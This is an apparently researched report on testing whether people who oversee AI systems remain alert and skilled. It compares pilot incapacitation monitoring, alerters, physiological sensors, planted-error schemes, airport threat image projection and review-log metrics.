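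This measure is crude because Sundelin and colleagues asked people how well they had performed, not how they compared with others, and most of the tests were new to them. A radiologist who knows how a normal day's reading feels might judge her own performance more accurately. Sundelin and colleagues also cite evidence that drivers' awareness of their own sleepiness predicts how badly they drive. An overseer is therefore worth believing when she says she is too tired to work, but she may be wrong when she says she is coping.

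People may find it harder to judge their own impairment after weeks of short nights than after one night without sleep. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, healthy young men's sleepiness ratings rose from 3.22 before a week of restricted sleep to 4.66 after four nights, then barely changed, reaching 4.73 after seven. In a separate experiment, *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, lapses of attention among people on five-hour nights increased more than twice as fast in the second week as in the first.

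The participants in *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity* noticed that they performed worse after mild sleep loss, but the paper cites earlier work in which people were less aware of the effects after repeated nights of short sleep. These experiments tested different people over different periods, so together they don't prove that people stop noticing their decline.

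Even an overseer who judges herself accurately may not tell her employer about a problem. Roelen and colleagues cite research suggesting that aviation medical examinations miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots fear losing their licences. They consider the available questionnaires useless for detecting these problems, since any pilot can see which answers the examiner wants.

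Pilots seem more willing to admit problems when their licences are not at stake. More than three quarters of some 7,200 pilots questioned by the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' organisation, said they had experienced "microsleeps" (Daleo, 2026, in *Survey*). The figure doesn't show how often microsleeps happen on a given flight, and a pilot may not notice every lapse of a few seconds. But an airline that relied on pilots to declare themselves unfit would probably hear about very few of them.

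### Self-assessment after working with AI

An overseer who works with AI may also misjudge her own ability because the AI produced part of the results she sees. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. The participants got about 13 right, three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but believed they had got about 17 right.

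Participants who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems. A second study, with 452 people, found the same overall pattern. It included a group that worked without AI, and it paid participants for judging themselves accurately.

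Fernandes and colleagues asked people to estimate their score with AI, but an overseer needs to know how good she is without it to judge whether she could catch its errors. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether people know this. Its 704 participants practised fraction arithmetic, most of them with an AI assistant, and then took a test without help. People who had practised with AI were not significantly worse at predicting their unaided scores than those who had practised alone, and all the groups underestimated themselves.

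The two results are compatible, because someone can overestimate what she and the AI achieved together and still have a fair idea of what she can do alone. Maier and colleagues' assistant also gave only guidance unless a participant asked for more, so people may have stayed aware of how much they were doing themselves. An overseer who always receives a finished answer has less evidence of what she can do alone.

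Some evidence suggests that AI can distort people's view of their own ability after they stop using it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed. Those who had worked with a confident AI remained more confident after they stopped using it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links routine reliance on AI to small or moderate declines in how accurately people judge themselves. But Maier and colleagues describe most research on handing mental work to AI assistants as theoretical or correlational, so the direction of causation is often unclear.

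People also underestimate how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted on average that they would use it for 33% of tasks, but they used it for 47%. For easy tasks, they predicted 20% and used it for 38%. An employer who wants to know how much unaided practice an overseer still gets should check the software's logs instead of asking her.

The overseer may benefit from seeing those logs too. Maier and colleagues showed some participants how much help they had been requesting and explained what this meant for their skills. The odds that these participants would ask for a complete answer fell by about half, and they did better on the unaided test. Such feedback is therefore useful for keeping people in practice, but a learner who sees it still doesn't know how many errors she would catch.

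### What a second pilot notices

Airline pilots watch each other as part of the job, and their training includes the "two communication rule". As Roelen and colleagues describe it, a pilot should suspect subtle incapacitation if a colleague fails to respond appropriately to two remarks, or to one if the aircraft has also strayed significantly from its normal flight profile. A working autopilot makes such a deviation unlikely, so the evidence has to come mostly from the colleague's replies.

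A colleague can notice things that the affected person misses. Roelen and colleagues asked pilots to describe grogginess after waking, in themselves and in others, and sorted the answers from random samples. Slow thinking accounted for 33% of the relevant answers about themselves but only 9% of those about colleagues. Incoherent or abnormal responses accounted for 3% and 25%, respectively. People who give strange answers often seem not to realise it, and slow thinking may be easier to feel than to observe.

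*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) completes the EASA project on letting one pilot fly alone in cruise. Zon and Roelen point out that a co-pilot can notice closing eyes, sweating, a change in skin colour or an illogical input, then ask questions to find out more. They found no sensor that covers such a wide range of signs.

The UN's civil aviation agency recommends a method for assessing pilots' medical risks that assumes a second pilot reduces the risk from incapacitation by a factor of 1,000. Roelen and colleagues think the true effect is hard to measure because nobody knows how often pilots become partly incapacitated. The small number of accidents suggests that having a second pilot works well. The main weakness is that a single cause can affect both pilots, such as the lack of oxygen on the Helios flight or a night schedule that exhausts them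 both.

A second pilot also catches ordinary mistakes. In one of the EASA project's simulator experiments, a pilot flying alone during a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the error only when the resting pilot returned and they went through the decision together. A pilot alone can check his own decisions, but if he misread the situation the first time, he may misread it again.

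Airlines could partly replace the second pilot by sending a member of the cabin crew to the cockpit every 15 minutes. If a pilot collapsed at a random moment between visits, the crew member would find him after an average of seven and a half minutes. In the 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, colleagues in the cockpit took an average of a minute and a half to notice, and a total collapse should be easier to notice. Zon and Roelen doubt that brief visits would reveal subtle impairment. A crew member could ask test questions, but the same questions at every visit would soon become routine. Most cargo flights could not use this method because they carry no cabin crew.

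This evidence should carry over fairly well to people who supervise AI, because the value of a colleague doesn't depend on the kind of machine. But many of these people work alone at a screen, and a manager who sees only their approvals can't hear them give a confused answer. Two reviewers who discuss difficult cases would have a better chance of noticing each other's decline. They might not notice disengagement, since an expert who skims can still talk intelligently about the few cases she has read.

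### Dead-man's controls and alerters

Trains and trams have long carried devices that check whether a lone driver can still respond. A dead-man's control is a pedal or switch that the driver must keep operating. If the driver stops operating it, the device gives a warning, then applies the brakes if there is still no response. An alerter prompts the driver at intervals, for instance by lighting a lamp that the driver must acknowledge.

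A pedal can stay pressed under an unconscious driver's foot. Roelen and colleagues cite the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia, in which the driver was incapacitated but the pedal remained active. An alerter is harder to satisfy by accident, because a limp foot cannot release a pedal and press it again at the right time.

But a driver who has answered thousands of signals may answer the next one automatically while barely awake. Roelen and colleagues list this automatic behaviour among the known problems with dead-man's switches, along with injuries from the repeated movement. More frequent signals would detect a collapse sooner, but they would also give the driver more practice at responding without thinking.

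Approval prompts for AI agents have the same weakness. The paid testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment responded to the prompt, so they would have passed any alerter's check. A company that counts regular approvals as proof of supervision is judging competence by a check that only detects whether someone responds.

Aircraft makers have tried to avoid extra signals by monitoring pilots' normal actions. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor tracks the use of cockpit switches, flight computer controls and the radio microphone. After a set time without activity, it displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE". In the early 2000s, Airbus worked on a similar monitor that showed a visual alert, then sounded an alarm if another minute passed without a response.

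Researchers tested the Airbus design with 28 pilots on 28 flights. According to Roelen and colleagues, pilots' inputs alone were not enough to assess impairment from fatigue reliably, and the system might also have needed to measure eye movements. In cruise, a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch anything for long periods, so a short limit on inactivity would disturb alert pilots and a long one would leave a sleeping pilot undetected.

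Someone monitoring an AI agent can go just as long without needing to act. An alerter for this job could require her to say what the agent is doing, instead of just clicking. A correct answer would suggest that she has been following the work, although she could look it up after the prompt appears. It would not show that she can recognise a dangerous step.

### Cameras, electrodes and reaction tests

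Physiological sensors can measure an overseer's state without waiting for her to act. Drowsiness detectors often use cameras to measure how long and how often a person blinks, and the percentage of eyelid closure (PERCLOS), because tired people blink slowly and their eyelids droop. These measurements can fail if the person wears sunglasses, has naturally droopy eyelids, sits in changing light or turns away from the camera.

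Eye trackers also record where a person is looking. If a physician approves a draft without looking at the paragraph about medication, she has almost certainly not read that paragraph. Evidence that she did look at it is less informative, because people can look at text without taking it in. Even so, gaze is one of the few physiological measures that can reveal disengagement in someone who is wide awake.

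Chest and wrist sensors, infrared cameras and seat sensors can all record heart rate. The absence of a heartbeat is a clear sign of incapacitation, provided the sensor hasn't slipped. When there is a heartbeat, its rate and variability are harder to interpret because they change with workload, stress and fatigue. Chest electrodes are the most accurate, but even talking can disturb their signal.

The system needs about five minutes of baseline data from the same person sitting still to detect a change. An airline could collect this when a pilot reports for duty, but if the pilot arrived exhausted, the baseline would reflect that exhaustion, much as it would for a driver who sets off drowsy.

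Skin conductance, another common measure, reflects emotional arousal through sweat gland activity, so a low reading may mean that someone is calm, bored or sleepy.

Brain measurements are more direct. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the head and can distinguish concentration from dozing or sleep. A full medical set may have 64 or more electrodes, usually with gel, though newer devices fit a few into headphones. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses infrared light to measure oxygen in the brain's blood. It is less prone to interference than EEG but responds more slowly and misses small changes.

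A reaction test needs only a phone. The overseer watches the screen and presses a button as soon as a signal appears, and the software records her reaction times and lapses. In Sundelin and colleagues' two-minute version, people who had gone a night without sleep had a median reaction time of 503 milliseconds the next morning, compared with 474 for rested people. That 29-millisecond difference would be hard to detect in one overseer without a good record of her usual times. Longer tests give more opportunity for lapses but also take her away from the work she is supposed to supervise.

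No one has yet shown that these methods can reliably replace a colleague. Roelen and colleagues conclude that no single instrument can measure every kind of incapacitation. In *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), Simons, Maher and colleagues write that suitable sensors and algorithms are either unavailable or not reliable enough. The two publications are only partly independent, because Simons worked on both.

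Good results in a simulator, such as those of the camera that detected drowsy drivers, are only weak evidence of how well a sensor will perform on the job. Neither Roelen and colleagues nor Zon and Roelen give an accuracy rate for any of these sensors in flight, and Zon and Roelen question whether eye tracking would be reliable in all operating conditions.

Road vehicles already use some of this technology. The European Union requires warnings based on driving or steering patterns, and some carmakers also monitor head movements and blinking, according to Roelen and colleagues. These systems tell the driver to take a break, so a false alarm does little harm. If an alarm took an overseer off duty, the sensor would have to be much more accurate.

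### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a hospital buys a sensor that flags 95% of unfit overseers (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of fit ones (its specificity). If 2% of checks are of unfit overseers, then 10,000 checks include 200 of unfit overseers and 9,800 of fit ones. The sensor flags 190 of the 200, but also 490 of the 9,800, so only 190 of the 680 flags, or about 28%, are correct.

How far the hospital can trust an alarm depends heavily on whom it checks.

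| Share of checks with an unfit person | Unfit people found, per 10,000 checks | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 of 10 | about 500 | 2% |
| 2% | 190 of 200 | 490 | 28% |
| 20% | 1,900 of 2,000 | 400 | 83% |

The same sensor could be useful at the end of a night shift, when many people are exhausted, and a nuisance on a quiet morning. Even when only 2% of people are unfit, an alarm raises the chance that the person is unfit to 28%. That would justify another check, but it would be a poor reason to accuse the person.

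The hospital could give everyone who set off an alarm a second, equally accurate test. If the two tests' errors were independent, 88% of people who failed both would be unfit, but the hospital would find about 180 of the 200 unfit people instead of 190. These figures don't hold if both tests make mistakes for the same reason. Two eyelid cameras would probably both flag a healthy physician with droopy eyelids, so a reaction test or a conversation would be a better second check.

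Continuous monitoring makes false alarms more of a burden. If the sensor made a separate judgement every ten minutes, a fit overseer would set off two or three false alarms in an eight-hour shift. She might soon start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

The problem is worse for rare emergencies. Roelen and colleagues' upper estimate for sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 64 is about once per million flight hours. A monitor that raised only one false alarm per 1,000 hours would raise nearly 1,000 for each real incapacitation, and in a single-pilot cockpit each false alarm could wake the resting pilot. Some of these alarms might be useful if they detected fatigue, which is far more common.

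Designers can reduce false alarms by making the system wait for stronger evidence, but then it responds later. Roelen and colleagues say that a pilot may have to be asleep, or even dead, for several minutes before an algorithm can report it reliably. That delay is often acceptable in a hospital but not in a car on a motorway.

### EASA's conclusion on flying with one pilot

The EASA project, the most thorough assessment of whether monitoring can replace a colleague, asked whether flying with one pilot at work in cruise could be as safe as flying with two. In June 2025, Zon and Roelen concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They wrote as contractors, but EASA reached the same conclusion in its own summary, which takes current cockpits as the reference and lists five areas of concern: monitoring for incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checking,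 and pilots' physical needs, such as using the toilet.

Zon and Roelen argue that a monitoring system should detect incapacitation about as well as a fellow pilot, who takes 90 seconds on average. The systems they identified were slower and less accurate, especially for partial or subtle incapacitation. They rule out several more direct measurements, including EEG and electrical recordings of the heart, because pilots would not accept such intrusive equipment. That leaves mainly cameras, records of pilots' inputs and response checks.

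The 90-second standard is weakly supported, because it comes from a single simulation more than 50 years ago. Roelen and colleagues suggest another standard, based on the certification rules for aircraft systems, under which a system should miss incapacitation no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. In their survey, pilots reported taking over from a subtly incapacitated colleague once every 1,667 hours. At that rate, a system could miss only one case in 60 and still meet the standard. The reported rate is probably inflated, but even if the true rate were a tenth of it, the system could miss no more than one case in six.

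The conclusion rests on a lack of information about monitoring systems, not on evidence that single-pilot cruise is unsafe, and better equipment could change it. Manufacturers told the project that the new aircraft would carry such systems, but did not explain how they would work or what they could detect. Zon and Roelen therefore had no basis for assuming that the systems would be good enough.

EASA now plans to concentrate on introducing advanced cockpit technology in flights with two working pilots. It says any later move to smaller crews would depend on data and experience from those flights. This is a sensible way to test a monitor, because the second pilot protects the passengers if the monitor fails and can report whether each alarm was right. The data would still lack cases that neither the monitor nor the second pilot noticed, so an airline would also need to test what the pilot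 being monitored can do.

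## Testing the overseer's work: planted errors, unaided samples and review records

A planted error is a known mistake that an organisation inserts into an overseer's ordinary work to see whether she catches it. For example, a clinic can give a physician an AI draft that includes a dangerous drug. This tests whether she notices the drug, which a sensor showing that she is awake cannot do. Because the clinic knows where the mistakes are, it can measure how often she catches them without waiting for the system to make a real one.

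Suppose the clinic planted the draft that recommends a painkiller to a patient with kidney disease. The doctor at the end of her night shift, the expert who skims and the supervisor who is out of practice would probably all miss the error, and the result would not show why. A camera might detect the doctor's drooping eyelids, but it would not detect the supervisor's lack of practice. To find out why each of them missed the error, the clinic could give them an announced test after a good night's sleep, which the doctor and the expert should pass and the supervisor should fail.

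### Building a planted-error scheme

The clinic first needs realistic errors to plant. It can draw on its own system's past mistakes, but this collection will lack the hardest ones to spot, because it includes only mistakes that somebody noticed.

Planted errors should include omissions as well as false statements. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI review tools on them. The best tool caught 71. Seven errors escaped every tool, and all seven were omissions, made by deleting information. The test involved no human reviewers, but people also find omissions hard to notice. A clinic that planted only false statements would not learn whether its doctors notice when an allergy has been left out.

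The planted cases must also look like real ones. The Houston Forensic Science Center tests evidence mainly for the city's police. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that its analysts completed 901 planted cases between 2015 and 2018 and recognised 51 of them. Some forms had suspiciously neat handwriting, so the staff who prepared them began writing messily or with the other hand. One examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. A planted sentence in an AI draft could also stand out if its style differed from the system's.

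Planted errors need safeguards so that nobody acts on them as if they were real. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the routine work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. They gave each case a fictitious name and a plausible history, and kept the radiologists' readings out of the official records. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned then that the case was a test. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case.

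A clinic could likewise invent a patient, though a family doctor who knows her patients might become suspicious. If the clinic instead altered a draft for a real patient, the software would have to intercept the draft after the doctor approved it and send a correct one. If that step failed, the patient would be exposed to an error the clinic had planted.

The clinic should count a planted error as caught only if the doctor corrects it, since people sometimes edit a draft and leave its mistake in. It should also count how often she makes correct drafts worse, because otherwise a doctor who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

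These checks take staff time. Houston aims for planted cases to make up 5% of its work, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time employees. Software could reduce the work of planting errors in AI drafts, but someone with medical knowledge would still have to write or check those errors.

### How many planted errors it takes

An employer needs about 36 planted errors in each period to tell an 80% catch rate from a 50% one, at the same significance level and power used for routine results. Checking routine results takes thousands of cases, and more as the system improves, but the number of planted errors needed doesn't depend on the system's error rate.

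Smaller declines take longer to detect. The last column of the table assumes that one draft in 20 contains a planted error.

| Catch rate falls from 80% to | Planted errors needed per period | Drafts reviewed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 290 | 5,800 |
| 60% | about 80 | 1,600 |
| 50% | 36 | 720 |
| 30% | about 12 | 240 |

A doctor who reviews 40 drafts a day would see 36 planted errors in 18 working days, or about two a day. That is fast enough to detect lost skill, dementia or a habit of skimming, but too slow to show whether she is fit to work on a given day. Suppose 2% of the doctors on duty are unfit and catch half of all errors, while the rest catch 80%. If a doctor misses one planted error, the chance that she is unfit rises only from 2% to about 5%.

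The clinic could still study fatigue by pooling doctors' results. If 20 doctors each saw two planted errors near the start of a night shift and two in the last hours, the clinic would have 40 results from each part of the shift. This would show whether the catch rate drops substantially late in the shift, without identifying any individual doctor as tired.

The clinic also has to decide in advance how many misses will lead it to act. Suppose it acts when a doctor misses 13 or more out of 36. A doctor who catches 80% of errors has about a 2% chance of missing that many, one who catches 65% has about an even chance, and one who catches 50% has a 97% chance.

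If the clinic repeated the test every month, even the doctor with the 80% catch rate would have about a one in five chance of failing at least once in a year. After a first failure, the clinic should therefore plant more errors before anyone considers a penalty.

### Projected threats at airports

Airports have used planted errors for about two decades. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses the alarm button, the machine immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag again without the projected image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

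Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million projected threat images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The machines added these images to about 2.9% of bags and had no automated explosive detection, so the findings concern people searching without AI. Screening still has much in common with overseeing a reliable AI system, because nearly every item is harmless and a miss can do serious harm.

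The researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. When the average catch rate was below 90%, about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. Decisions that affect someone's job call for a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 projections, and reaching 0.9 took 481. Screeners saw about 345 in six months, so a typical screener's six-month score met the 0.8 standard but not the 0.9 one.

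These numbers are larger than 36 because they are for comparing screeners, most of whom differ from their colleagues by only a few percentage points. The figure of 36 is for detecting a much bigger difference, a fall from 80% to 50% in one person.

Catch rates at the airport rose over the four years, which made the scores less useful. By the last six months, it took 189 projections to reach a reliability of 0.7, twice as many as at the start, because so many screeners were close to a perfect score. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or had become familiar with the stored images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

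An earlier study, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), had the same problem when it compared scores from odd and even days. Among 333 screeners who caught nearly all of an easy set of threats in cabin bags, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.33 after seven months. Among 74 screeners of checked baggage, who saw harder images, it was 0.70 after one month.

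Houston's results have this weakness too. Its analysts completed all 901 planted cases satisfactorily, which is reassuring about the laboratory but can't show which analysts are better.

Hofer and Schwaninger also found that cabin screeners raised an alarm on anywhere from 0% to 19% of bags when there was no projection. Some of those bags contained real prohibited items, but a spread this wide suggests that some screeners are much readier than others to suspect a bag. That would raise their catch rates even if they were no better at recognising prohibited items.

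Airports test whether projection scores predict performance on real threats by sending people through security with hidden weapons. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners found the item 79% of the time. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding it. But Buser and colleagues found that screeners caught projections more often than real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone would catch 90% of real threats.

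### How planting changes the work

Planting errors makes them more common, which may itself make people more vigilant. If an AI system errs in 0.1% of drafts and a clinic plants errors in another 2%, its doctors will see errors about 20 times as often.

People miss more when targets are rare. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers during routine work, where about 1% of mammograms showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists examined the same cases in a test session where half of the mammograms showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The radiologists also knew that the second session was a test, so the frequency of cancer may not explain the whole difference.

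Extra vigilance could help patients while the scheme is running. But the measured catch rate would then overstate how well the doctors worked before the scheme began, or would work if the clinic ended it.

Some of the apparent vigilance may also be a greater readiness to raise the alarm. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had students and other young adults search images for letters or blurred discs that stood in for tumours. When extra targets were planted, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes. However, they compared one person screening with planted targets to two people screening, not to one person screening without planted targets, and no clinic would plant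 nearly as many.

A clinic can limit the effect by planting fewer errors, but the test will then take longer. If one draft in 100 contained a planted error, the doctor who reviews 40 drafts a day would need 90 working days to see 36 planted errors.

Staff may also learn to recognise the planted errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 X-ray images with projected threats. In about one image in six, something looked artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to the laptop and belt beside it. Poor alignment like this raised detection by about 6.5 percentage points. Threats that seemed to pass through a solid object were no easier to find.

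The overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that without the badly aligned images, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of projections instead of 11.7%. They suggest projecting threats onto moderately cluttered bags, where artificial images are less common. The larger risk is that screeners start looking for odd angles instead of bombs, and so might miss a real bomb that doesn't lie at an odd angle.

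Planting errors frequently can also teach people that every error is a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the machine reports no projection. For this reason, among others, they want airports to keep running covert tests. Similarly, a doctor who finds an error in a draft and learns that the clinic didn't plant it could wrongly conclude that she misread the record.

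### Test sets for breast-screening readers

Breast-screening readers in the UK also take announced tests through a scheme called PERFORMS. They examine sets of 60 difficult mammograms, about a third of which show cancer, and compare their answers with the known diagnoses. Organisers flag readers who score far below the others and may offer them advice or further training. *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2.7% of the readers tested in an international screening trial were identified as having extremely low cancer detection.

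A test set is easier to run than a planted-error scheme, because nobody has to disguise the cases and no patient is at risk. Every reader also sees the same cases, so no reader scores worse because they drew harder ones. But readers know they are being tested, so an expert who skims at work would read the test set carefully. A test set therefore measures skill better than it measures ordinary engagement. *Blind testing in firearms* makes the same criticism of announced tests in forensic laboratories, where analysts may behave differently than in routine casework.

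Test results predict performance in real work, but only weakly. Among 452 readers in England, those flagged by the PERFORMS test found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for the others. Across all the readers, the correlation between cancer detection in the test and in real screening was 0.18.

This is partly because real detection rates depend heavily on luck. A reader who examined 4,500 mammograms, the minimum for this comparison, would find about 35 cancers, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about six. A weak correlation with such a noisy measure doesn't mean the test is poor, but a low score is still only modest evidence of how an individual performs at work.

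*Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* gives a reason to look at false alarms too. Among its 41 readers, those who found more of the cancers in the test tended to show larger increases in real cancer detection. But readers with larger increases also tended to correctly clear fewer healthy women in the test, so some of them may just have been quicker to suspect cancer.

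A clinic could build a similar set from AI drafts with known errors and test its doctors on it twice a year. The test would have revealed the supervisor's loss of skill, but the expert would have passed it.

### Unaided samples and judgements recorded first

An employer can also test skill by switching the AI off for some cases. In a South Korean hospital, 11 radiologists read chest X-rays without the AI's results in September and November 2021, and with them in October and December (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023, *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*). The study measured speed, not accuracy, but a hospital could use the same arrangement to check its radiologists' unaided skill if it later established which readings were right.

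Working without AI took these radiologists little extra time, an average of 1.5 seconds per image, or about four hours for the 9,571 X-rays they read that way. The more serious drawback is that some patients would miss the benefit of the AI.

At the detection rates in the Swedish mammography trial, a radiologist would have to read about 5,200 mammograms without AI for the sample to include 36 cancers. The clinic would find about five fewer of those cancers at screening than it would have with AI, and might have to wait two years to learn which ones the radiologist had missed.

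The clinic can avoid most of this harm by asking the overseer to record her own judgement before she sees the AI's answer. Patients still benefit from the AI, and the clinic gets a record of what she can do alone. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first did not protect people from bad advice, but it did provide a record of their unaided judgement.

Houston uses a similar method for some firearms cases, where a second examiner works without seeing the first one's conclusions. In eight of 40 such cases, the two reached different conclusions and had to discuss them. These results don't show which examiner was right or how many disagreements the usual method would have missed, but a second examiner who could see the first one's conclusion might have accepted it.

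Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output takes time. A doctor might need only a few seconds to mark an X-ray normal or abnormal. For a message to a patient, she would have to note the main points of her advice before reading the draft, which would use up much of the time the AI was meant to save. A clinic could require this for one randomly chosen message in 20, provided that she couldn't see the draft until she had made her notes.

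People who score well unaided may still oversee the AI poorly. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, NHS readers became much worse at finding the cancers that the AI had missed once they could see its results, and an unaided sample would not have revealed this. To measure how well people catch the AI's errors, an employer has to test them on cases the AI gets wrong, with its advice visible.

### Reading times, overrides and requests for evidence

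Review software can record how long an overseer spends on each case, how often she disagrees with the system and whether she opens supporting documents. These records take little effort to collect and cover every case. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using them to look for signs that someone supervising an AI agent has stopped paying attention, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same.

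But faster review can be a benefit of AI. In a study by Shin and colleagues, radiologists took an average of 13.3 seconds per X-ray with AI and 14.8 without it. They saved time when the AI found nothing wrong, taking 10.8 seconds instead of 13.1. When it marked an abnormality, they took about the same time with AI (18.6 seconds) as without it (18.4).

Reading times can't show whether the radiologists moved faster through normal X-rays because the AI confirmed what they saw, which would be a sensible way to divide their attention, or because they looked less carefully for anything the AI had missed. The X-rays also differed between the two periods. Fewer were abnormal when the AI was on, perhaps because radiologists could use its scores to pick easier cases.

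Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether people still take longer over complicated work. Shin and colleagues' radiologists would pass this check, since they spent longer on X-rays to which the AI gave a higher abnormality score, and the pattern was stronger when they could see its results. But an abnormality that the AI misses gets a low score, so radiologists could pass even if they had stopped searching for such cases. A hospital could test for this by planting X-rays with abnormalities that the AI misses. If radiologists read faster but still catch these, the time they save is a real gain.

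Override rates are also hard to interpret. If a system errs in 1% of cases and the overseer corrects only real errors, she will override 0.8% of outputs when she catches 80% of errors and 0.5% when she catches half. Detecting that drop would take about 11,000 cases per period, and an improvement in the system could cause the same drop.

The third signal is whether an overseer asks for more information when a decision is riskier. If a doctor approves a draft about medication without opening the list of the patient's drugs, she cannot have checked the draft against that list. Opening the list is only weak evidence that she did check, since she may not have read it. An expert may also need fewer documents than a novice, so it makes more sense to compare an overseer with her own past behaviour than with her colleagues.

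These signals are most useful for deciding where to plant errors. If a doctor's review time falls by half, the clinic could give her more planted errors for a few weeks. Her catch rate would then show whether she had become more efficient or less careful.

### Gaming the measures

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures like these are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people start aiming for it. An overseer whose manager tracks review times can leave a draft open without reading it. If the manager tracks overrides, she can change a few words in every tenth draft, and if he tracks requests for evidence, she can open each document and close it again. Someone who has to record her own judgement first could ask another AI system for the answer.

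Results on planted errors are harder to fake, because the overseer has to find the errors. She could still warn colleagues about the ones she has found, or flag anything doubtful to avoid missing any. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on similar tests, which gives screeners a reason to cheat. Managers can cheat too, by planting easy errors to make their department look safe.

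The Houston laboratory gives a gift card to analysts who correctly identify a planted case and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. Analysts must explain their reasoning, which helps the laboratory make its next planted cases more realistic. Hundl and colleagues say that the reward also made staff acutely aware of the programme. A clinic that copied this scheme might learn how to improve its planted errors, but it might also encourage doctors to look for fakes.

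Monitoring can also harm the people it covers. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as workplace surveillance and point out that an employer could collect the data to support oversight and later use them to judge performance. An overseer who fears this has more reason to game the measures. If the clinic first uses the results only to study shifts and departments, its staff risk less by working normally.

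### What has been tried with overseers of AI

Researchers have often planted errors to test people who work with AI. In the Pakistani trial, they inserted flawed diagnoses into ChatGPT's advice, and Anthropic's vendor put a dangerous command into a permission prompt. These experiments measured how a group performed on one occasion. The evidence on planting errors routinely and on scoring the same people for months comes from airports and a forensic laboratory.

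| Method | Tried with people who use or oversee AI | Still mainly a proposal for overseeing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | In experiments with doctors and users of coding agents | Regular scores for individual overseers |
| Unaided samples | In colonoscopy studies and on chest X-rays | Routine checks of an overseer's skill |
| Judgement recorded first | In the heart-sound experiment | A permanent record for later audits |
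| Review time and override rate | Measured in a hospital and among users of coding agents | Warning signs that an individual's attention is falling |
| Requests for evidence | No trial as a test of attention | Comparing requests with the risk of each decision |

Regulators have begun to recommend some of these methods. The EDPS's checklist includes simulated anomalies. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" in its *Human review* guidance, where an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. The guidance also advises organisations to log when reviewers override an automated decision and what they considered.

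*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies using AI to develop AI record, for a sample of outputs, whether a person reviewed each one, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects were found later. This would take less work than planting errors, but the record would omit defects that nobody discovers. If the people who look for defects later are as tired or out of practice as the original reviewers, the record could make the original reviews look better than they were.

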